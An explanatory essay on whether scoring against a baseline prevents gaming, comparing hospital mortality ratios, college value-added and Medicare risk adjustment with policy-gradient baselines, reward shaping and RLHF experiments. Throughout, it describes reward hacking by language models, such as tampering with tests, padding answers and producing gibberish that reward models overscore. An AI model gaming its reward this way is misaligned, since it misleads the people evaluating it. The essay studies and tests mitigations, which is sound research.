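# Does scoring against expected performance prevent reward gaming?

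## Scores relative to expectation in institutions and in reinforcement learning

Many organisations judge performance by comparing a result with a prediction of that result. The comparison has the same form wherever it turns up:

score = outcome − expected outcome

The expected outcome comes from an expectation model, which may be a statistical formula, an average of past results, a trained neural network or the mean result of a group of peers. The model's output for one case is called the baseline. English hospitals and colleges, American health insurers and the programs that train AI language models all use scores that compare the actual outcome with a baseline, either as a difference or as a ratio. These scores correct an unfairness in raw results, but that doesn't settle whether they stop people and programs from gaming the score or move the gaming from the outcome to the expectation.

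### A hospital, a college and an insurer

Two invented hospitals, Hill and Vale, illustrate the unfairness. Each treats 1,000 people. Suppose that 1% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk patients die nationwide.

| | Hill | Vale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk patients | 900 | 500 |
| High-risk patients | 100 | 500 |
| Deaths | 24 | 48 |
| Raw death rate | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Expected deaths | 19 | 55 |
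| Deaths minus expected deaths | +5 | −7 |
| Deaths divided by expected deaths | 1.26 | 0.87 |

Vale's raw death rate is twice Hill's, but Vale takes five times as many high-risk patients. Fewer of Vale's patients die than the national figures predict, while more of Hill's do. Ranking the two by raw rates would make Hill look better than it is because of the patients it happens to get, and would give Vale a reason to send its sickest patients elsewhere.

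England publishes a measure of deaths relative to expectation for its hospital trusts, the public bodies that run one or more hospitals. *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) divides the number of patients who died in hospital or within 30 days of discharge by the number expected from average English figures, given the patients' characteristics. A ratio above 1 means that more patients died than expected. In the year to March 2026, 99 of the 118 trusts fell within the range that the statisticians treat as expected, 11 were above it and 8 were below. Seven of those 8 had also been below it the year before, which is equally consistent with a lasting difference in care and a lasting difference in record-keeping.

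The statisticians who produce the ratio call a high value a "smoke alarm", a reason to investigate, and say it does not measure quality of care. They also warn that some trusts now record same-day emergency patients in a different dataset, and that this alone may raise a trust's ratio even if no patient fared worse.

England scores schools and colleges for students aged 16 to 19 on value-added, the difference between students' results and those their earlier attainment predicts. The calculation in *16 19 accountability measures technical guidance* (2026) sorts everyone who sat a given exam, such as A-level chemistry, into up to 20 bands by their grades at 16 and averages the results in each band. A student who gets an A and whose band averages a C scores +2 grades. The college's score in the subject is the mean of its students' scores, so five students on +0.25, +0.35, +0.50, −0.60 and −0.80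 give it a score of −0.06. Because the expectation is a national average, students' scores average zero across the country, so one college can score above zero only if another scores below.

An expectation model also needs past data to learn from, and that data can be missing. The corresponding score for 16-year-olds, Progress 8, does not exist for 2024–25 or 2025–26. *Secondary accountability measures* (2025) explains that, because of the pandemic, those pupils never sat the primary-school tests that would have supplied the baseline. The Department for Education continued to publish their raw attainment, with a caution about using it to judge schools.

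The third case is Medicare Advantage, which lets members of Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people, get their cover from a private insurer. The insurer receives a fixed monthly sum per member and pays for that member's care. According to MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, the core of this sum is a base rate multiplied by a risk score (*Medicare Advantage Program Payment System*, 2024). The score depends on the member's age, sex, past diagnoses, disability and a few other traits. Officials scale it so that the average for members of traditional Medicare is 1. If the base rate is 1,000 dollars and the risk score is 1.3, the insurer gets 1,300 dollars. If the care costs 1,200 dollars, the insurer has 100 dollars left for administration and profit.

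The payment is the baseline here, and the insurer's margin is the score. The purpose is the same as with Hill and Vale. Under a flat payment, an insurer would do best by signing up healthy people. Risk adjustment, which corrects the payment for predicted cost, should make a sick member as attractive as a healthy one. But the prediction uses diagnoses that the insurers themselves submit. KFF's *How Medicare Pays Medicare Advantage Plans* (2025) explains that insurers have an incentive to record more diagnoses because doing so generally raises the payment.

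### The same subtraction in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward, a single number, after each one. The program's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training adjusts the program's parameters to make highly rewarded actions more likely. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer.

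Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer. They then train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those preferences, and use its score as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, reduces the family of algorithms behind it to one line:

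change in parameters ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and the factor with the gradient sign ∇ is the direction to shift the parameters to make that action more likely. Ψ measures how good the action was. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative.

The obvious choice for Ψ is the raw reward, and it works badly. Suppose that a reward model gives every answer to some prompt between 5 and 9 points. Then every sampled answer gets a push upwards, the poor ones included, and only after a great many samples do the better ones pull ahead. It helps to know what this policy usually earns from this prompt. That is the value function, V(s), the average reward that the policy can expect from situation s. Write Q(s, a) for the average reward after taking action a there. The advantage is the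 difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the model's answers to a prompt average 6 points, an answer that gets 8 has an estimated advantage of +2. An answer that gets 5 has an estimated advantage of −1, so training makes it less likely.

Nobody knows V(s) exactly, so algorithms estimate it in different ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method that early RLHF work made popular, trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic is another large model that predicts the coming reward at each token, or word fragment, of the answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, has no critic. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the mean of their rewards serves as the baseline. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25, so the correct answer scores +0.75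 and each of the others −0.25. The standard version then divides these scores by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. PPO's critic resembles the hospital formula, since both are models fitted to many past cases, while GRPO is closer to marking a class on a curve.

### What counts as reward hacking

A reward model's score is a proxy for what people want, so an answer can score well without being what they want. Lambert gives the example of models that learn to write long, confident answers, which score well but help no more than shorter ones, and of models that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model favours them. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that harm it. Institutions do this as well as machines. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with a boat in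 a racing game that circles to collect bonus items instead of following the course, and with universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

Their formal definition concerns pairs of reward functions. Let J₁(π) be the reward that policy π can expect under the proxy and J₂(π) what it can expect under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

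J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true reward. Suppose an owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards a cleaning robot only for the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 while its true reward falls from 2 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may choose any policy, including randomised ones, the proxy is unhackable only when both rewards rank all policies in the same order or one of the rewards is constant. Nearly every real score is hackable in this sense, so the definition is of little use for telling bad scores from tolerable ones.

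Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make the same complaint and bring in a point of comparison, the base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving before anyone optimises the proxy. A reasonable proxy is one that correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy meets. Reward hacking has occurred when a policy optimised for such a proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy had:

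J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

where R is the true reward. Their traffic simulation makes a plain example. A few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, the true aim is to cut everyone's commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving the two go together. Optimise average speed, though, and the self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them wait without end. Total commuting time came out at about 25 times that of the base policy. In the RLHF experiment, where a larger reward model stood in for the truth, optimising the smaller one took the true score from 16.4 down to 9.2.

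The two definitions can classify the same institution differently. Suppose a hospital pads its records but also treats its patients a little better than before. Its score is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition no reward hacking has occurred, because the patients are better off. The looser everyday sense of the term includes the padding whether or not patients benefit.

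### Two uses of a baseline

PPO and GRPO still train the policy to earn a high reward. The baseline is used only in the update, where it makes learning steadier. Lambert notes that subtracting a number that depends only on the situation doesn't change the average update. His sample PPO code also treats the advantage as a constant in the gradient calculation, so the critic's prediction stays fixed when the policy learns from an answer.

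With a residual reward, by contrast, the agent's objective is to maximize outcome minus baseline. An insurer profits from the difference between its risk-adjusted payment and its costs. A college that cares about its standing wants a high value-added score, regardless of the grades behind it. Developers can give a language model the same kind of objective by rewarding each answer for how far its score exceeds that of a reference answer written by a fixed earlier model to the same prompt.

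If an agent cannot change the baseline for a given case, maximizing the residual is the same as maximizing the outcome for that case. An agent that can change the baseline can also raise its score by lowering it, which need not involve doing anything well.

### Ways to raise the score without better work

Hill has 24 deaths, compared with 19 expected. Its managers could reduce the excess by saving more patients. If they don't, they could still reduce it in several other ways.

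- They can fake the outcome. If only deaths on the ward counted, Hill could discharge people who were about to die; England's 30-day window blocks much of that. The machine version in the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues is a simulated robot that should water tomatoes and can instead stand in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear watered.
- They can inflate the inputs to the expectation. Suppose that Hill records 60 of its 900 low-risk patients as high-risk. Expected deaths rise from 19 to 24.4, and the hospital passes from worse than expected to better than expected with the same 24 deaths. This is upcoding. The line between it and honest work is blurry: MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) uses the neutral term "coding intensity" for insurers' habit of recording more diagnoses, and lists both fraud and plain thoroughness among its causes.
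- They can choose the cases, or cream-skim. Say that Hill's doctors can tell that 20 of the 100 high-risk patients really face a 30% chance of death, where the formula has 10%. Turning those 20 away removes 2 expected deaths and, on average, 6 actual ones, so the excess falls from 5 to 1. Selection need not be deliberate, and MedPAC counts it together with coding intensity as the main reason why Medicare will spend an estimated 14% more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would on the same people in the traditional programme. Colleges have an opening here too, since a student who sits the exam and fails counts towards value-added and one who withdraws beforehand does not. A language model in training mostly has to answer whatever prompts it gets.
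- They can lower the expectation, if it comes from Hill's own record. A hospital that has to beat last year's figure gains from a bad last year. It also has a reason to hold back in a good one, because success raises the next target, and economists call the resulting loss of effort the ratchet effect.
- They can weaken the peers. Hill can hardly shift an average over 118 trusts. In a comparison among three neighbouring hospitals, however, keeping a useful technique to itself would improve its score. The peers in GRPO are the same model's other answers to the prompt, which makes it much less clear who would be weakening whom.

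People can also fake outcomes and pick cases under raw scores, and risk adjustment is meant to make the crudest case-picking pointless. The other three routes exist only when the score subtracts an expectation. We need to determine, separately for hospitals and language models, how much of the old gaming the subtraction removes and how much new gaming it encourages.

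## Why subtracting a baseline leaves an exploit as attractive as before

In the textbook version of the policy update, subtracting a baseline does not make an exploit less attractive. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) proves that, for a family of learning rules called REINFORCE, the average update points towards higher expected reward whichever baseline the rule subtracts. The one-line update in Lambert's textbook descends from these rules.

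### The algebra

Take a single prompt s. After the policy gives answer a and earns reward R(a), the update is

(R(a) − b(s)) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where b(s) is the baseline. To see what the baseline contributes, average its part of the update over all the answers the policy might give:

Σ π(a | s) · b(s) · ∇ log π(a | s)

1. The baseline is the same number for every answer, so it moves outside the sum.
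2. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π / π. The π in the denominator cancels the π in front, which leaves b(s) · Σ ∇π(a | s).
3. A sum of gradients is the gradient of the sum. The probabilities of all the answers add up to 1 however the parameters change, and the gradient of a constant is zero:

b(s) · ∇ Σ π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

Training can make one answer more likely only by making others less likely, so raising or lowering every answer's reward by the same amount doesn't change the average update. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) describe this update as the covariance between the reward and ∇ log π, which stays the same when a constant is added to the reward.

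Only the first step needs a condition, which is that the baseline must not depend on the answer. Within that limit it can be a constant, a running average of past rewards, a critic's forecast or even a random number, and it doesn't have to be accurate. A hopeless critic, used purely as a baseline, gives the same average update as a perfect one. (PPO usually also lets the critic's later predictions stand in for rewards that have yet to arrive, and errors in those predictions can bias the update.)

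### An honest answer and an exploit

Suppose a model can respond to a programming prompt in two ways. The honest answer solves the problem and earns a reward of 1. The exploit tampers with the tests and, because of a flaw in the reward, earns 3. The model picks each response half the time.

Let one parameter control the choice, with higher values making the exploit more likely. If p is the probability of the exploit and the parameter is its log-odds, then ∇ log π is 1 − p for the exploit and −p for the honest answer. Here those are +0.5 and −0.5. The expected push towards the exploit is therefore

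0.5 · (3 − b) · 0.5 + 0.5 · (1 − b) · (−0.5) = 0.25 · [(3 − b) − (1 − b)] = 0.25 · 2 = 0.5

and b has dropped out.

| Baseline | Push after an exploit | Push after an honest answer | Average push | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −3.5 | +4.5 | +0.5 | 16 |

In the last row, the baseline is 10 and the average push towards the exploit is the same as with no baseline. This row is the most likely to mislead, because the exploit scores −7 every time, which looks like a stiff penalty, but the honest answer scores −9. A hackable proxy also stays hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Subtracting a fixed amount for each prompt lowers every policy's expected reward equally, so any pair of policies that made the proxy hackable before still does.

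A penalty on the exploit alone would change the direction of the push. If the designers subtract 2.5 points from the exploit's reward, it earns 0.5, and the push becomes 0.25 · (0.5 − 1) = −0.125, away from the exploit.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, took this approach with a model that answers multiple-choice medical questions. They trained it with REINFORCE, using a learned baseline to steady the training. Earlier work had found that models trained on such questions learned to skip the reasoning and state the answer in the space reserved for it, or to put their reasoning outside that space. To discourage this, they deducted from the reward when the reasoning resembled stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and when too many words came before the reasoning section. They report less reward hacking and good accuracy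 relative to the models they compared. Somebody has to notice an exploit before such a deduction can be written for it.

### Why anyone subtracts a baseline

The variance column in the table shows how much steadier a baseline can make learning. With no baseline, half of the samples push the model towards the exploit and half push it away. With a baseline of 2, every sample pushes it in the same direction by the same amount.

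In this example the best baseline is the mean reward, but that is partly luck. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) derives the baseline that minimises the variance in language-model training. It is an average of the rewards in which each answer counts in proportion to the squared size of its gradient:

b* = E[R · ‖∇ log π‖²] / E[‖∇ log π‖²]

If the model used the exploit only one time in ten, the mean reward would be 1.2 while b* would be 2.8. Han and Hu expect a similar gap in practice, because longer answers have larger gradients and length tends to correlate with reward. The mean, which is the usual baseline, may therefore be far from optimal, but this makes training less efficient without changing the average update.

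GRPO's group mean doesn't quite meet Williams's condition, because it includes the reward of the answer being scored. Han and Hu show that this is harmless. The mean of the other answers' rewards does meet the condition, and using the group mean instead only multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G, where G is the size of the group. With four answers, every update is three quarters as large, whether the answer is honest or an exploit.

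A baseline doesn't change the average update and, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says, affects only the variance of the gradient, but that variance can decide where a training run ends up. Williams discusses a learner with two possible outputs, both with positive rewards. Without a baseline, every output it tries becomes more likely, so it performs a kind of biased random walk. It drifts towards the output with the higher reward but has some chance of settling permanently on the other. With a baseline anywhere between the two rewards, it always moves towards the output with the higher reward.

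In the programming example, the exploit earns a higher reward than the honest answer. A model trained without a baseline could settle on the honest answer by accident, and a sensible baseline removes that possibility. If the baseline affects this kind of gaming at all, it makes the model learn the exploit more reliably.

### Adding up over several steps

The argument so far covers a model that answers one prompt and stops. In longer tasks, early steps affect the situations the model faces later, so corrections at each step could add up to a total that depends on which steps it takes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified which corrections leave the optimal policy unchanged.

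Their question came from reward shaping, where designers add extra rewards to guide a learner that would otherwise wait a long time for feedback. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on their paper, quotes a well-known failure. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it extra reward for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

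In Klassen's small version of the problem, the bicycle loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The designer then adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, so a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back earns 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this forever, so it earns more by never reaching the goal than by collecting the 100 points.

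Ng and colleagues' solution is to give each situation a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay only for differences in potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next situation, and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the potentials along the road are 0, 3, 6 and 9 and γ = 1, a step forward still earns −1 + 3 = +2, but a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip therefore totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

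The same thing happens on any route. Without discounting, the extra rewards over T steps are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. With discounting, the total is γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out the conditions under which the first term disappears. In a task that never ends, it shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that does end, designers usually set the potential of the final situation to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting point, so the learner cannot influence it.

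Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount. The best policy stays the best, and an exploit that beat honest work by 2 points still beats it by 2 points. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe.)

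The advantage has this structure built in. If the potential is the value function V, the shaped reward for one step is

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and its average for a given action is exactly the advantage A(s, a). The middle term, γV(s′), is the value of the position in which the action leaves the learner. An action that earns a good reward now and ruins the next position gets a low advantage.

### The term that institutional scores leave out

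Risk adjustment normally subtracts the expected result for each case separately, so it has no counterpart to γV(s′), the discounted value of the next state.

A hypothetical clinic looks after one diabetic patient for two years and gets a score out of 100 each year for the patient's health. If it does regular check-ups, the patient stays stable and the score is 80 in both years. If it drops the check-ups and puts the time into an exercise programme, the first year's score rises to 82, but the patient develops kidney disease and the second year's score is 50. The formula sets the expected score at 80 for a stable patient and 50 for one with kidney disease.

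| | Check-ups | No check-ups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health score, year 1 | 80 | 82 |
| Health score, year 2 | 80 | 50 |
| Total health score | 160 | 132 |
| Year 1 minus expected | 0 | +2 |
| Year 2 minus expected | 0 | 0 |
| Total residual | 0 | +2 |
| Advantage of the choice in year 1 | 0 | −28 |

Dropping the check-ups gives the better residual. The formula worked as intended in each year separately, but the clinic that let the patient deteriorate had to beat a total of only 130 points, compared with 160 for the other clinic.

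The advantage includes those missing 30 points. At the start, a clinic that keeps up the check-ups can expect 160 points over two years. Dropping them earns it 82 points now and leaves it expecting 50 more, so the advantage is 82 + 50 − 160 = −28, which is also the true loss in health.

The main difference between an advantage in reinforcement learning and an institution's risk-adjusted score is that the risk-adjusted score compares each case only with its own expected result, so it doesn't penalize making the next case worse. Medicare Advantage pays insurers more for a sicker member, whether the illness came from bad luck or neglected care. If next year's payment exactly covers the extra cost, the insurer's margin that year is the same whether or not the member became sicker. The insurer still bears some of the loss, because the payment is based on past diagnoses and rises only after the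 first costs of a new illness. Doctors also have reasons outside the payment formula to prevent illnesses such as kidney disease.

In some institutions, the scores come closer to telescoping. In an English school that teaches pupils from 11 to 18, results at 16 are the outcome in one value-added score and help set the expectation in the next, so poor results at 16 lower the first score and raise the second. The two effects would cancel exactly only if both scores used the same scale and carried the same weight. A college that admits its students at 16 has no earlier score for those results to lower, so it gets only the second effect.

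When a language model answers separate prompts from a fixed list, its answer to one prompt doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so the baselines add up to the same total whatever it does. Even a pure residual reward therefore leaves its incentives unchanged. This holds less well in a long task where each step sets up the next, if the designers score every step against the performance expected at that step.

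### Where the result stops holding

The baseline cancels only if it doesn't depend on the answer, is simply subtracted in the update, and either can't be influenced by the learner or telescopes when summed. Each of the following cases breaks one of these conditions or disrupts the averaging itself.

- **The baseline depends on the answer.** If it predicted 1 for the honest answer and 3 for the exploit, both would score zero and the model would learn nothing from either. Bin Tarek and Beheshti's baseline network reads the model's internal state over the tokens it has just generated, so strictly speaking it falls outside Williams's theorem. Potentials have a similar trap. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that one research group published a method for turning any bonus into a potential that depends on the action, and that another group later showed it could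 change the optimal policy.
- **The software caps its correction weights.** Large training systems often generate answers with one program and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities. Engineers correct for this by weighting each answer by the ratio of the two probabilities, and cap extreme weights to keep training stable. Han and Hu show that a constant shift in the reward then no longer cancels. As an exaggerated example, suppose that the policy in training would use the exploit half the time but the generating program uses it one time in five. The correct weights are 2.5 for the exploit and 0.625 for the honest answer. With a cap of 2, the average push towards the exploit is 0.35 without a baseline and 0.45 with a baseline of 2, against 0.5 with no cap. The baseline now matters, but in this case it restores part of the exploit's pull. Han and Hu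 find that subtracting the group mean restores the invariance when the weights apply to whole answers, but that it generally leaves a bias when they apply token by token.
- **The learner affects which cases it meets, and the baselines do not telescope.** The clinic is one example, and an insurer that steers towards people whose costs the formula overestimates is another.
- **The learner gets credit for later changes in the baseline.** PPO gives no such credit, but a hospital that has to beat its own record does get it. A changing potential isn't a problem in itself. Bahrpeyma cites a theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows it, provided that each step subtracts the potential in force when the learner leaves a situation and adds the one in force when it arrives in the next. Bahrpeyma warns, however, that the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to potentials that depend on the learner's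 own internal state.
- **The score divides the difference by the group's spread.** With equal numbers of honest answers and exploits in a group, the scores come out at −1 and +1 whether the exploit earns 3 or 300.
- **The difference passes through a curve.** If the reward is f(R − b), and f flattens out at both ends, the push is 0.25 · [f(3 − b) − f(1 − b)], which depends on b. With the standard S-shaped logistic curve it is about 0.12 for a baseline of 2 and about 0.01 for a baseline of −2. The exploit still earns more than the honest answer, because the curve never slopes downwards, but the gain from exploiting can become very small.

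## What happened when language models were rewarded relative to a reference answer

A flattening curve can shrink the gain from an exploit, and developers have tried this on language models. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a reward that they call Preference as Reward (PAR):

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score for the new answer, and r_ref is its score for a reference answer that the fixed starting model gives to the same prompt. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5, a lead of 2 points earns 0.88 and a lead of 4 earns 0.98, so further improvement can add at most 0.02. By default the method draws ten reference answers and averages the ten results, although one works about as well.

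PAR's name comes from the Bradley–Terry assumption behind most reward models, that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(score of A − score of B). PAR's reward is therefore the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference.

Subtracting the reference score doesn't by itself change which answers the policy learns to favour, because its average contribution to the update is zero. The sigmoid changes how much reward each answer gets. In the earlier programming example, the honest answer earned 1 and the exploit earned 3. With a reference score of 0, PAR gives them 0.73 and 0.95, so the exploit still earns more, but the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.22.

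### The Gemma experiment

Fu and colleagues ran their main comparison on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. They made the starting model by fine-tuning Gemma2-2B on the preferred answers in about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with rated answers. They trained a reward model from the same base, and it picked the preferred answer in about 70% of held-out pairs. Then, for each version of the reward, they ran PPO against that reward model for one pass through the prompts.

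DeepSeek-V3, a far larger language model, judged each trained model's answers against the starting model's on a standard set of test prompts. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain score | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Standardised by mean and spread | 0.03% | 0.1% |
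| Clipped | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the lead over a reference | 47.6% | 53.8% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 70.9% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 75.4% |

The model trained on the plain score lost nearly every comparison with the model it started from. Its answers were more than twice as long, and some were gibberish. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one model trained this way wrote about "cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens". When asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, another praised the Caribbean's beaches at length and gave no comparison.

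Standardising the score did nothing to stop this. Standardising subtracts a running mean and divides by a running measure of spread, which doesn't change the order of two answers scored at the same moment. The running mean is a baseline in the sense of the previous section, so the failure is expected from the algebra. But this result isn't a clean test of a reference answer, because the running mean covers all prompts together.

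Clipping's failure is more surprising, since clipping puts a ceiling on the reward. But the ceiling was also computed from running statistics, so it presumably rose as the policy learned to score higher. Fu and colleagues found that fixed ceilings did help. Min-max scaling did well, although it also uses running statistics and is linear. It squeezes the reward into a narrow range, which makes the usual penalty for straying from the starting model larger relative to the reward. That may be enough to explain its success over a single epoch. In a second epoch, its win rate fell while PAR's held up.

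A single judge's verdicts are weak evidence for ranking close results. The gap between 67.0% and 70.8% could easily reflect bias in DeepSeek-V3, but the gap between 0.1% and 70.8% could not, given what the losing answers looked like. Fu and colleagues also used a second judge, GPT-5-nano, and checked it against human judgments on 200 examples.

### Why a better-paid exploit can stay rare

Because PAR still pays the exploit more, its success has to come from the size of the gap.

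RLHF normally charges the policy for making an answer more probable than it was under the starting model. If β is the strength of that charge, and training continues until nothing more can be gained, an exploit e and an honest answer h end up in the ratio

π(e) / π(h) = π₀(e) / π₀(h) · exp[(R(e) − R(h)) / β]

where π₀ is the starting model and R the reward. Fu and colleagues set β to 0.005. Suppose that the honest answer leads the reference by 4 points and the exploit leads it by 10. Under the plain score the gap is 6, and training multiplies the exploit's relative probability by e^1200. Under PAR the gap is 0.018 and the factor is about 36. If the starting model would write the exploit once for every million honest answers, it remains very rare.

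Now suppose the leads are 1 and 3. PAR's gap is 0.22. Dividing it by 0.005 gives 44, and e^44 is about 10^19, so the exploit would take over completely at the optimum. PAR therefore gives lasting protection only on prompts where honest answers already lie far up the flat part of the curve. On other prompts, it relies on training stopping before the optimum, which may well happen with one or two epochs. Fu and colleagues describe the benefit similarly, as delaying the onset of hacking and widening the window for stopping early.

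The sigmoid also flattens a little too late. In the Gemma runs, the reward model's estimated preference tracked the judge's verdicts only up to about 0.8. That value corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over the reference answer, where the sigmoid's slope is still 64% of its maximum. Somewhat beyond that lead, the policy still gains noticeably from higher scores, even though they no longer mean better answers.

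Applying a curve to the reward also can't help when the reward takes only two values. If a program earns 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing, tampering with the tests earns the same reward as solving the problem, and the two rewards stay equal under any increasing function.

England's hospital ratio also has a flat stretch, the range that the statisticians treat as expected. A trust can change its label by padding its records slightly only if it is near the edge of that range.

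### What the reference answer contributes

None of the runs in the table subtracts a reference answer and does nothing else. An older experiment did. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, introduced the log-sigmoid reward:

reward = log σ(r − r_ref)

The reward comes from defining a good answer as one that a rater would prefer to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, an answer is good with probability σ(r − r_ref). The goal was for training to favour each answer in proportion to that probability raised to the power 1/β. Training with a penalty of strength β favours each answer in proportion to exp(reward/β), so setting the reward to log σ(r − r_ref) achieves this.

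In their example, one answer beats the reference 99% of the time, another beats it 99.9% of the time, and β is 1. The plain score makes the second answer about 10 times more likely relative to the first, while the log-sigmoid transformation makes it 1.01 times more likely. A person would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it.

In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed reward beat the plain one at every distance from the starting model, according to two judges. It also made the model less prone to formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models scored too highly.

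Wang and colleagues then tested the subtraction and the curve separately. Subtracting the reference without the curve left performance unchanged. Using the curve without the subtraction made performance worse than with the plain score. Fu and colleagues similarly found that the ordinary sigmoid did far worse without a reference than with a single one.

Reward models learn only from differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change how well the model fits its training data, so a score of 3 may be poor on one prompt and excellent on another. A curve fixed at zero therefore flattens too early on some prompts and too late on others. Subtracting the reference answer's score helps only by making the curve flatten at a comparable level of quality on each prompt.

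The reason PAR did so much better than the log-sigmoid in the Gemma runs is less clear. Far above the reference, the two curves rise almost identically, each gaining about 0.018 as the lead grows from 4 to 10. Far below it, PAR's sigmoid levels off, while the log-sigmoid keeps falling without limit. The two methods also use different references. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set r_ref at the score that only 15% of the starting model's answers would exceed, so their curve starts to flatten at a higher score than PAR's. Either difference could matter, and the results in the table aren't enough to separate their effects.

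One result from the same period seems to contradict the finding that subtraction alone does nothing. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, subtracted the mean score of several reference answers, with no curve, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by PPO. On 100 prompts that tested harmlessness, evaluators preferred its answers to those of plain PPO in 32% of cases and preferred plain PPO's in 15%, with ties in the rest. (GPT-4 did the judging, and people settled the unclear cases.)

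But Shen and colleagues also changed the scale of the reward. They dropped the usual division by a running measure of its spread, which they found slowed learning, and multiplied the contrastive reward by a factor that brought its average back to that of the original score. With PPO, the reward's scale affects both the critic and the balance between reward and penalty, so the results can't be attributed to the subtraction alone.

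Their theoretical argument doesn't settle it either. Suppose that a reward model passes a fraction c₀ of bad answers, fails a fraction c₁ of good ones, and that a share p of the answers are good. The average plain reward is then

c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁) · p

The plain reward already contains the factor (1 − c₀ − c₁), which Shen and colleagues credit to their method. This factor gives less weight in training to prompts where the reward model errs often. Subtracting a reference removes the constant c₀, which did not affect the ranking of policies.

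### Other models and other algorithms

PAR's advantage shrinks or disappears in several of the later comparisons by Fu and colleagues, which cover four models of up to 9 billion parameters. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained with PPO, using the plain score led to reward hacking and then collapse, while training with PAR remained steady. On Qwen3-4B, PAR made little difference. Fu and colleagues suspect that this model's earlier training in reasoning had made it less sensitive to the shape of the reward.

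Under GRPO the effect was weaker still:

- On the two Gemma models, both rewards were fairly stable, with mild hacking late in training.
- On Llama 3.1 8B, the plain score kept rising while the win rate fell from about 68% to 52%. PAR showed the same divergence but ended near 62%.
- On Qwen3-4B, the plain score finished slightly ahead, at about 84% to PAR's 81%.

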